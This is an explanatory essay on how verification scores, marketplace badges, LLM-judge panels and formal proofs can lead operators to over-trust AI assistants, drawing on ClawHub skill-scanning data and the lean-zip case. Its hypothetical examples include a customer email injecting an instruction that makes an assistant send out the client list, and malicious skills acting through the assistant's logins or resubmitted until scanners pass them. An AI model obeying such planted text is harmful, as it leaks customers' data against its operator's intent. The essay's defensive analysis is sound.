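# Why a passing verification score can lead operators to over-trust an AI assistant

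## What a verifier checks and what the assistant does

An AI assistant, often called an agent in the technical literature, is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on them through tools, such as by sending mail, running code or editing files. Operators, the people and organisations that deploy assistants, usually install some components that strangers wrote. They cannot inspect all of these by hand, so they depend on verifiers. A verifier is any procedure that examines some limited thing and returns a verdict. Malware scanners, test suites, proof checkers, human auditors and language models that grade answers are all verifiers. A favourable verdict is a pass, and it often comes with a short public sign called a badge. The operator wants to know how the assistant will behave, but the verifier has usually examined something narrower.

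Suppose the office manager of a small firm runs an assistant that answers routine mail. On a public marketplace, she finds an instruction file for chasing late invoices, with a badge reading "passed, 96/100". She installs it and, because of the score, turns off the setting that requires her approval before the assistant sends anything. The verifier checked only the file, but the assistant will interpret it, combine it with the firm's other instructions and customers' messages, and send mail in the firm's name.

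ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw assistant, hosts instruction bundles known as skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a document of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, reference material and a list of declared capabilities. Once installed, a skill becomes part of the assistant's effective program. When its description looks useful for a task, the assistant loads the whole skill text into its context window, the text from which the model works out what to do next. An audit by Koi Research, cited in the paper, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. OpenClaw now scans every published skill through VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

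### From the file to the sent message

Eight links connect the invoice file to a message in a customer's inbox, and some information drops out at each.

The verifier examines one version of one file. On ClawHub, the registry computes a hash of each skill, a fingerprint of its exact bytes, and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. Changing even a comma changes the fingerprint, so the verdict applies only to those bytes. Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose and the authority it requests fit the context in which the assistant operates. That context is not in the bundle, and nobody at the marketplace knows what else is in the firm's mailbox.

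The specification is the written statement of what the artifact is supposed to satisfy. The office manager worries about problems such as a leaked price list or a threat to a customer who has already paid. Somebody has to turn these worries into checkable conditions, such as "contains no known malware" or "declares every tool it uses". Anything that can't be put in this form is left out, as tact towards a customer in a dispute probably would be.

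The verifier then applies the specification with the tools it has. ClawHub uses three scanners. Static analysis searches code and text for dangerous patterns. VirusTotal pools the results of about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, analyses the instructions and declared capabilities for risks specific to assistants. Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' output on 67,453 skills and found very little agreement. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, and 81.9% of all flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Of the 206 skills that the registry finally ruled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. We can't tell from these figures which scanner is right, because a language model produces the registry's ruling and Koc and colleagues have not yet released human labels to compare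 it with. The figures do show that each scanner covers a different part of the same skill. None of the three fully observes what the assistant does when it runs the skill.

ClawHub's review step combines the three scanner results with provenance and other metadata, and returns one of three verdicts: clean, suspicious or malicious. The verdict alone doesn't show which scanner flagged a skill or the reviewing model's confidence rating, which was high for 87.1% of skills and medium or low for the rest. A numerical score can also hide the reason for a deduction. In the invented case, the four points missing from the score of 96 could reflect an absent licence note or an instruction for the assistant to copy an outside address on every message.

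A badge shows the public the verdict, usually without the date, the version, the specification or the name of the verifier. OpenClaw does better than the invented marketplace here. It links each skill's scan status to the full VirusTotal report, although this helps only users who open the report. It also tells users to review the permissions a skill requests and warns them that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

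The operator then has to interpret the badge. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and treat certification labels as one kind of cue people use to judge the former. The accuracy of that judgment depends on whether the cue is relevant and available, and on whether the person notices it and uses it well. They add that one person's assessment becomes a cue for the next. When the office manager tells a colleague that the invoice file is "verified", the colleague, who never saw even the 96, has only her word to rely on. Their model is conceptual, so experiments are needed to show how badges actually affect people.

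*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), a single-author design proposal, uses a skill's verification level to decide when an assistant needs human approval. Each skill has one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. While an unverified skill is active, a person must approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email. At the declared level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within a stated list, and the assistant can then take the listed actions without asking. Metere relaxes the check because people who face a prompt for every action soon approve everything. That seems right, and he limits the relaxation to what the verification covered. But if sending email is on the list, a declared skill lets the assistant do it unsupervised on the evidence of one person's reading of a file.

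The office manager's switch has no such limit. It applies to the assistant's mail account, whichever text prompted the message. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that an attacker can exploit the same weakness, because without isolation between a skill's logic and the assistant's authority, a malicious skill can act through the assistant's logged-in sessions.

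Finally, the assistant writes and sends a message. The invoice file, the customer's email, the firm's other instructions and the underlying model all shape that message. Koc and colleagues note that what an assistant does with its tools can differ from what a skill's text suggests, and that confirming the behaviour generally requires running the skill in a sandbox and recording what happens.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

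In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces this usage to William Howden in 1978. If a program is meant to square its input, the oracle accepts an input i and output o when o = i². Some oracles are much cruder. For some purposes, it is enough to check that the program did not crash, and when nothing better is available, the oracle is a person looking at the screen.

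Barr and colleagues make the idea exact. Let a stand for a sequence of test activities, that is, things done to the system and responses observed. A test oracle D is a partial function that assigns true or false to such sequences; "partial" means that for some of them it gives no answer. Alongside D they define an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which covers every sequence and is always right. Then

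- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever the oracle accepts really is correct;
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

A test oracle cannot in general have both properties, and G itself cannot be obtained in all but the most trivial cases. An oracle in the testing sense is therefore fallible, and it makes sense to ask where it fails. Recent work on assistants uses the term in this sense. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes an evaluation protocol that requires testers to fix the oracle before the run and forbids them to derive it solely from the output of the system under test. Otherwise a system's report about itself, however authentic, could become the standard for judging that same report.

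G is an oracle in the everyday sense of a source that is never wrong. Much of the trouble with a badge comes from treating a D as G.

### Two errors that come apart

Verifier-as-oracle is the error of treating a verifier's pass as conclusive proof of safety. An operator who makes it ignores two possibilities. The pass may be a false pass, which is a pass for an artifact that lacks the property in question. Or the file may meet the specification and be dangerous anyway, because the specification left the danger out. (How likely a false pass is depends on the verifier's error rates and on how common bad files are.)

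Trust transference is the error of extending trust from a checked artifact to an unchecked system that contains it or acts on it. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word for it. It distinguishes claims about an agent, such as its model version or permission set, from claims about a tool or artifact, such as where a release came from. Someone who transfers trust uses a claim about an artifact as though it were a claim about the agent.

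Either error can occur alone. Suppose the office manager takes the 96 as proof and doesn't read the file, but still approves every outgoing message herself because she has never thought the assistant reliable. The scanner missed a line that adds an outside address to each reminder, so her belief about the file is false, and the verifier-as-oracle error caused it. But she hasn't transferred her trust in the score to the assistant, and she may well catch the stray address when the first draft reaches her.

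Suppose instead that she knows scanners miss things, so she reads the file line by line and correctly finds nothing wrong. Because the file is good, she then lets the assistant send mail unsupervised. A week later, a customer's email includes an instruction to send the full client list, and the assistant complies. Metere's threat model includes this route, in which hostile text reaches the assistant through material that a benign skill told it to read. The pass was sound and she never mistook it for proof, but she was wrong to draw a conclusion about the assistant from a fact about the file.

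A better scanner would have helped with the stray address but not with the client list. Keeping the approval step would have helped with both, but it takes the manager's time and works only as long as she actually reads what she approves. Extending trust is sometimes justified. If the firm's mail server refused to deliver to any address outside an approved list, that limit would also apply to the assistant, whatever it tried to send.

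Both names describe patterns of inference and do not belong to a single theory. The evidence on how these patterns arise and what harm they do comes from four fields whose researchers mostly work separately: software verification, human factors (the study of how people work with machines), auditing and AI evaluation.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is still the standard account of the operator's psychology. It reviews research on pilots, ships' crews, plant operators and others who supervise machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which with an assistant means delegating a task or skipping a check. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the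 intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See take this sequence from Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's work in social psychology. The sequence matters because other factors, such as workload and lack of time, can intervene along the way.

So how much people trust an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. With three hundred messages waiting, the office manager might let the assistant answer them while trusting it very little. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches in both directions. Much research describes people who say they trust a system but don't use it. The evidence that people rely on systems they say they distrust is newer and more limited. In one cross-cultural preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements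 about as much after advice from either. Anyone who wants to know how a badge has affected an operator should therefore look at which checks the operator dropped, as well as at what the operator says.

Over-trust is trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Operators can also trust a system too little, as in some paper mills where they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Giving operators only reasons to distrust badges would push them towards the same mistake.

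Functional specificity, another of Lee and See's terms, bears directly on trust transference. It is the degree to which a person trusts a machine's functions and modes separately. An operator whose trust has low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole system, so learning that the invoice instructions passed a scan slightly raises their trust in everything the assistant does. Philosophers also argue that trust should be specific. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that trust always involves one party trusting another with regard to a particular task.

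They also distinguish trust that the available evidence supports from trust in something that is actually trustworthy. Lee and See define over-trust only by the match between trust and the system's real capabilities, so an operator can commit both errors without over-trusting if the assistant happens to be reliable. The office manager who switched off approvals because of a score of 96 may go for months without a bad message. Her trust would then roughly match the assistant's reliability, even though the badge gave her no good reason for it.

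## How much a passing result should change an operator's estimate

The badge does give the office manager some reason to think better of the invoice file itself. How much better depends on the share of files on the marketplace that are bad to begin with (the base rate, b), the share of bad files that pass (the false-pass rate, f) and the share of good files that pass (t). The score of 96 is none of these. Of all the files submitted, a share bf is bad and passes, and a share (1 − b)t is good and passes, so

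P(bad | pass) = bf / (bf + (1 − b)t).

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose the marketplace hosts 1,000 files, of which 50 are bad, and its scanner passes 20% of the bad files and 95% of the good ones. Ten bad files and about 902 good ones pass, so about 1.1% of the passed files are bad, compared with 5% of all files before the scan. The pass has cut the manager's risk on this file to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was.

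The scanner's effect is easier to see when the same calculation is done in odds. The odds that a file is bad start at 50 to 950, and a pass multiplies them by f/t, here 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If bad files pass as often as good ones, the ratio is 1 and a pass should not change the operator's estimate. This would be true of a scanner that rejected four files in five at random, even though it would look very strict.

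Firms rarely install only one file. If the manager adds 40 files that passed the scan to her assistant's instructions, and each has an independent 1.1% chance of being bad, the chance that all 40 are good is 0.989⁴⁰, or about 64%. The chance of at least one bad file is therefore about 36%, which is much lower than the 87% chance with 40 unscanned files but still more than one in three.

This estimate assumes that the files are independent, which is a weak assumption. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found one party that had generated more than 40 malicious skills on a single pattern. (They work for Snyk, which sells security scanners.) A scanner that misses one of these skills will probably miss the others. If an operator takes several files from the same publisher, the expected number of bad ones is still 0.44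 in 40, but they tend to come together, so the operator is less likely to have any and more likely to have several.

The answer also depends on the invented 5% base rate, and three counts from ClawHub show how widely plausible base rates vary. Koi Research's audit found that 11.9% of the skills it covered were malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 in 3,984, or 1.9%. The registry's own automated review classified 0.3% as malicious. These counts measure different things. Snyk's team had no time to review everything its scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum, and the registry's figure covers only skills that were still public at the end of May 2026. An operator still has to choose a base rate, and with the invented scanner's error rates held fixed, that choice determines most of the answer.

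| Share of files that are bad | Share of passed files that are bad | Chance of at least one bad file in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (registry rulings) | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 1.9% (Snyk's confirmed cases) | 0.4% | 15% |
| 5% (invented case) | 1.1% | 36% |
| 11.9% (Koi's audit) | 2.8% | 68% |

The rate of bad skills depends on how "bad" is defined. Snyk's scanner found at least one critical-level security issue in 13.4% of the same 3,984 skills, about seven times the share that its staff confirmed as malicious.

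### What a clean record can support

To measure a false-pass rate, someone has to collect files known to be bad, without using the scanner to find them, and count how many pass. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of 76 confirmed malicious skills. This does not establish a false-pass rate of at most 10%, because they built the set by manually confirming skills that their own scan had flagged. Malicious skills that the scan missed could not enter the set, which partly explains the high catch rate. They say the result holds only for their hand-curated test set.

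They also report no critical-level false alarms on the 100 most used skills listed by skills.sh, another marketplace. A percentage error can't be calculated in the usual way from zero failures, but the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced no failures less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. A hundred skills without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%.

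The bound depends on conditions that are easy to violate. The trials must be independent, share one failure rate and resemble the cases the result will be applied to, and the tester must fix n in advance and be able to recognise a failure. The 100 most used skills are not a random sample of honest skills, and the scanner may well flag obscure honest skills more often. The count also concerns good files that the scanner wrongly rejects, which is a less serious mistake for the office manager than passing a bad file. To put the false-pass rate below 1%, a tester would need about 300 bad files, found by other means, and the scanner would have to reject all of them.

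The rule also applies to drafts the manager reads herself. If she reads 100 and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be 3% per message, and the next 300 messages could contain nine bad ones. If most of the 100 were near-copies of the same reminder, her effective sample size is smaller than 100. If no customer sent anything hostile while she was reading, she has no evidence of how the assistant handles hostile mail.

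Selective reporting also invalidates the bound. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% and a vendor tests in batches of 100. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures. If the vendor runs five batches and publishes the best one, there is about a 22% chance that the published batch has no failures.

### When bad files get more than one try

Like that vendor, a publisher whose file fails can change it and submit it again. If every bad file gets up to five independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. About 34 of the 50 bad files then get a badge, and 3.6% of passed files are bad. The chance that at least one of 40 passed files is bad rises from 36% to about 77%, even though the scanner is the same. (This assumes that honest publishers don't resubmit. If they do, the 3.6% becomes 3.4%.) With fourteen attempts, a bad file is more likely to pass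 than a good file submitted once, so a badge becomes slight evidence that a file is bad.

Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can push the figure either way. A scanner that looks for fixed patterns returns the same verdict on the same bytes every time. Suppose a fifth of the bad files contain something the scanner cannot see and the others always trip it. The false-pass rate on one attempt is 20%, exactly as before, and after five identical attempts it is still 20%. On the other hand, a publisher who learns which line caused the rejection, and rewrites only that line, may do much better than 67%. (Training a model against a verifier can have the same effect without anyone intending it.)

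A language model's repeated attempts at the same problem show how much dependence matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

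Much of the research on resubmission comes from this setting, in which a model writes answer after answer until one passes. Most of these studies assume an accurate verifier, but *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that one is rarely available. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) dropped the assumption in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the exercises' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether each program was correct. A program that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones was a false pass. One such program rounded down every number in a list, which had no effect in the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

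Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes become more common with later attempts. This happens even though the model doesn't remember its earlier attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks in one or two attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Their simplified model uses values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B: 58% of tasks are easy and Llama gets them right 87% of the time, 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% among programs that first pass on the second attempt, and to 58% among those that first pass on the third.

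So at some point another attempt does more harm than good, even if attempts are free. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of a false pass as four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When they counted false passes as harmful enough, the best number was zero. They tested 2024 models on small coding exercises, so the exact numbers will be out of date. But the mechanism requires only that tasks vary in difficulty and that the verifier sometimes makes mistakes.

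Iyengar gives an exact formula for the simplest version. Take one task, let each new answer be right with probability p, and submit a randomly chosen answer from those that pass. After N answers, the chance of having submitted a right one is

S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p).

The bracket is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s does not depend on N, and success can never exceed it. This factor is the same Bayes calculation as before. With p = 0.95 and the marketplace's rates, a/s is 98.9%, which leaves the same 1.1%. Extra attempts on a single task raise the chance that something passes but don't change the quality of what passes. Retries lower that quality when the items retried are worse than those submitted the first time, as with hard tasks in the coding experiments and rejected bad files on a marketplace.

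The two papers seem to conflict on whether weaker models produce more false passes. Stroebl and colleagues find that they do. Iyengar finds that on HumanEval the false-positive rate rises with a model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication. But the two papers measure different rates. Iyengar's is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f, while the 2024 experiments by Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then with Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each is more likely to pass.

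If publishers start writing their files with better models, a scanner's false-pass rate measured on last year's files is likely to be too low. Iyengar advises measuring again whenever the generator changes. For verifiers that give a score, the threshold is part of the problem. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker model's, and the difference disappeared once he re-tuned the threshold for each.

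### What an average of 96 can hide

Suppose the score of 96 is the average of 25 checks, each marked out of 100. A file would score 96 if it lost four points on every check, but also if it got full marks on 24 checks and zero on the check for instructions to copy mail to an outside address. An average is a fair summary only if a good result on one check can make up for a bad result on another, and a good licence note does not make up for a leak of the client list.

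Averaging across verifiers has the same effect. If only three of VirusTotal's seventy or so engines detect a new password stealer so far, about 96% of the engines report the file as clean. In the ClawHub data, 192 of the 206 skills that the registry ruled malicious had no issues reported by SkillSpector, the scanner that reads a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. If the registry had averaged the results of its three scanners, SkillSpector's clean results would have improved the scores of those 192 skills.

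A high SkillSpector score means more risk, so someone who took a 96 for a near-perfect mark would have it backwards. Skills that the registry ruled clean averaged 22, and suspicious ones averaged 59. But two skills that scored 100 were also ruled clean, one of which copies meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login. Its score reflected how much access it needs, which was openly disclosed.

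Choosing the highest-scoring file, rather than any file that passes, depends on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of its range, where the few bad items are the ones it overrates most. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, a scorer that combines many weak verifiers. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the answer with the top Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

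### What disagreement between scanners shows

ClawHub uses three scanners, the natural remedy when one misses things, but they seldom flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues report that no pair's flags overlap by more than 10.4%, and that all three scanners flagged only 468 of the 67,453 skills (0.69%). Cohen's kappa is between 0.045 and 0.082 for every pair, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

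The overlap between tools is low partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others did. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.75% for VirusTotal and 6.57% for static analysis. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the pair would have shared only 4,434 of 32,856 flagged skills, or 13.5%. The actual overlap was 10.4%, and SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills and could have overlapped by 85%, but they overlapped by only 6.5%, which reflects a real difference in what the two tools detect.

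A clean result from one scanner is therefore a poor guide to what another would find. But the disagreement between scanners does not give the operator a false-pass rate for any of them. Three perfect scanners that each looked for a different danger would disagree nearly all the time, and so would three scanners that flagged skills at random. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which skills are bad, and Koc and colleagues state that they measure agreement and do not estimate how many skills are malicious. Two scanners could also disagree about almost everything they flag and still miss the same bad files, since a file that neither flags does not count as a disagreement.

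Of the 206 skills the registry ruled malicious, VirusTotal missed 27%, static analysis 87% and SkillSpector 93%. If the misses were independent, all three would have missed about 22% of the skills. They actually missed 24.3%, which the registry caught from provenance and other context. That is close to independence, but it is weak evidence because the model that made the rulings saw the scanners' results first. It was probably less likely to rule a skill malicious when all three had cleared it, so the true share of malicious skills that all three miss may be higher.

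### When a second verifier adds information

In the invented case, ten bad files and about 902 good ones have passed the first scanner. A second scanner helps only if it passes a larger share of these good files than of the bad ones. Its accuracy on files in general doesn't matter here, because the first scanner has already removed the easy cases.

Suppose the second scanner has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. It passes two of the ten bad files that the first scanner passed, and about 857 of the good ones. Of the files with two passes, 0.23% are bad, and the chance that at least one of 40 files is bad falls from 36% to 9%. If half of the bad files that fooled the first scanner also fool the second, the figures are 0.6% and 21%. If the second scanner misses exactly the same bad files as the first, all ten get through and the second pass provides no extra assurance.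 Requiring two passes also means rejecting more good files. In the independent case, the number roughly doubles, from 48 to 93.

Researchers have measured this kind of dependence most closely in panels of language models that act as judges. A common summary is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0 every vote counts in full, and with ρ = 1 the whole panel is worth one judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those, where independent judges of the same accuracy would have been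 right 99.99% of the time. On 51 items all nine were wrong. Many of the items divide people as well, so some shared "errors" may reflect real ambiguity, although Kohli's estimates put at most about a third of the shortfall down to difficulty.

More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on pairs of responses with known preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges, while a mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones counts as 3.8. Yet on the same 400 pairs, the three frontier models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time and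 the mixed panel's 91.5%, since the formula measures how independent the votes are, not how accurate. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did better.

Correlated votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops and estimated that their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel outperformed each individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

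Whether repeating the judge call helps depends on the task. Iyengar shows that taking a majority of several calls lowers the ceiling a/s exactly when it raises f/t, the ratio of the acceptance rate for wrong answers to the rate for right ones. On MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, the extra calls didn't help: going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports gains from repeated evaluation, and from splitting the criteria into parts, when a model judges long runs by assistants. Operators need some cases with trusted answers to tell which kind of task they have, because the judges' agreement alone doesn't show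 it. For a marketplace scanner, that means re-checking some of the files it passed.

Dependence also matters when someone counts each vote as a separate trial. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs, each with ten votes from five models judging under two prompts, and tested whether one set of responses was better. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Similarly, 100 test messages that ten judges all approve count as at most 100 trials under the rule of three, so the bound stays at 3%.

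## What a correct verification leaves unchecked

The scanners, tests and judges described so far all pass some bad work. Formal proof comes closest to passing none, so it is a good case for seeing what a pass leaves open when the verifier has made no mistake. Someone writes the specification as an exact logical statement, and a person or a program then writes a proof that the code satisfies it. A small program called a kernel checks every step of the proof against fixed rules. Lean, a programming language and proof-checking system, works this way. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that testing gives confidence while proof gives a guarantee, because one proof covers every possible input. The rule of three doesn't apply, because there is no sample to generalise from.

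An operator who relies on such a guarantee can still run into problems in four ways. The specification may omit the property that matters. It may misstate what its writer meant. The program may contain code that the proof doesn't cover. Or there may be an error in the checking tool or another part of the trusted base, which is everything the verification assumes to be correct without checking.

### Programs that satisfy the wrong specification

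A very small example comes from Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025). A function called inc is supposed to add one to a whole number, but the programmer has written

inc(x) = x − 1.

If the specification requires only that inc turn an integer into an integer, this function is provably correct. If the programmer notices and adds the property inc(x) > x, the faulty version fails, but x + 2 would still pass. If the programmer writes the inequality backwards, as inc(x) < x, the kernel will accept a proof for x − 1, and nobody will be able to prove the right program correct.

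Even inc(x) > x has an exception. In many programming languages, integers have a fixed size, and adding one to the largest gives the smallest. A proof that assumes integers are unlimited misses this case. Computer Things points out that informal correctness proofs of binary search, a standard way of looking things up in a sorted list, made this mistake.

The newsletter's real example is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have published formally verified versions, but most of them probably have a bug. The Lean version, for example, adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter that carries several marks, because the marks count towards the text's length but take up no width on the screen. The proofs cover the text's length but not how it looks, which is what users care about. Closing this gap would be hard because the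 core Unicode specification, which defines the characters, runs to 1,243 pages, and it's unclear how anyone would write "people will see these lines as aligned" in logic.

De Moura thinks that proving a program exposes wrong assumptions, because they show up as statements that nobody can prove. This works when the program and the specification disagree, but if the same misunderstanding shaped both, the proof succeeds. For example, if inc is meant to increment x but the program returns x − 1 and the specification requires inc(x) < x, the program passes. A shared misunderstanding seems most likely when one model writes both the program and the specification from the same short request.

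*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an attempt to manage this risk. In five weeks, Hickey directed a group of AI agents in building a chain of software and a small processor, with Lean's kernel checking the mathematics. He points out that no kernel can check whether the specification is what the person wants, or whether the proved statement means what its reader thinks it means. To address the first problem, he writes the requirements in prose before any work starts and has them adversarially reviewed for gaps and contradictions. To address the second, the agents restate each specification in simpler terms, and the kernel checks that the proved statement implies the restatement, so what the reader sees may be weaker than the theorem but never stronger.

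Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's record. Over two weeks in July 2026, however, the numbered log of other errors reached 256 entries, including measured claims with the wrong scope and traps in the statements themselves. This is one specialist's account of his own project, but it suggests where errors will occur once a kernel checks the proofs.

His processor also shows how much of a system can lie outside a proof. The design he first submitted for manufacture held its state in 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells). Only 288 (31.9%) came from designs that the kernel had checked, and agents wrote the circuitry for the other 614. Hickey publishes these figures and says which checker covers each link in the chain, but someone who heard only that he had verified a system from application to silicon would probably guess a much higher share than 31.9%.

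### The lean-zip test

In April 2026, a blogger tested a verified program hard enough to show where its proof stopped. The program, lean-zip, is a version of zlib, a compression library written in C that countless systems use. At the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, Kim Morrison had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rewrite zlib in Lean with very little guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests and came with machine-checked theorems. In ordinary notation, the main one is:

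for every compression level ℓ and every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

Anything smaller than 1 GB therefore survives a round trip intact. In February, de Moura stated this size condition and explained it as a by-product of the proof, because Claude needed some limit on the number of steps and chose one that was large enough. But in *Lean*, his slides for a talk in March, de Moura (2026) summed up the result without the condition, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." A later version of the theorem, in the developers' slides, Lean (2026), replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller sets.

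The theorem also doesn't guarantee compression. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, although zlib's tests would presumably catch them. It applies only to compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, so it doesn't cover maliciously crafted files, and it doesn't bound memory use. The project proved other theorems, including round trips for related formats, but each has its own limits.

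*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent tested a program that had been verified in Lean. The blogger first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then fuzzed the program, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It also used tools that detect illegal memory access, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

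They found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but they did find two faults.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved any theorem about this parser. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file for a denial-of-service attack. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

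The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes. It calculated this total in 64-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 2⁶⁴ − 1 and anything larger starts again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime would set aside only 23 bytes and then try to read up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever lay beyond. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers commonly exploit. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it, and the fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was awaiting approval when the blogger last updated the post.

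In both cases, the parser accepted the bad number because it didn't compare the header with the file. If it had, neither file would have done any harm, but the fault in the runtime would have remained.

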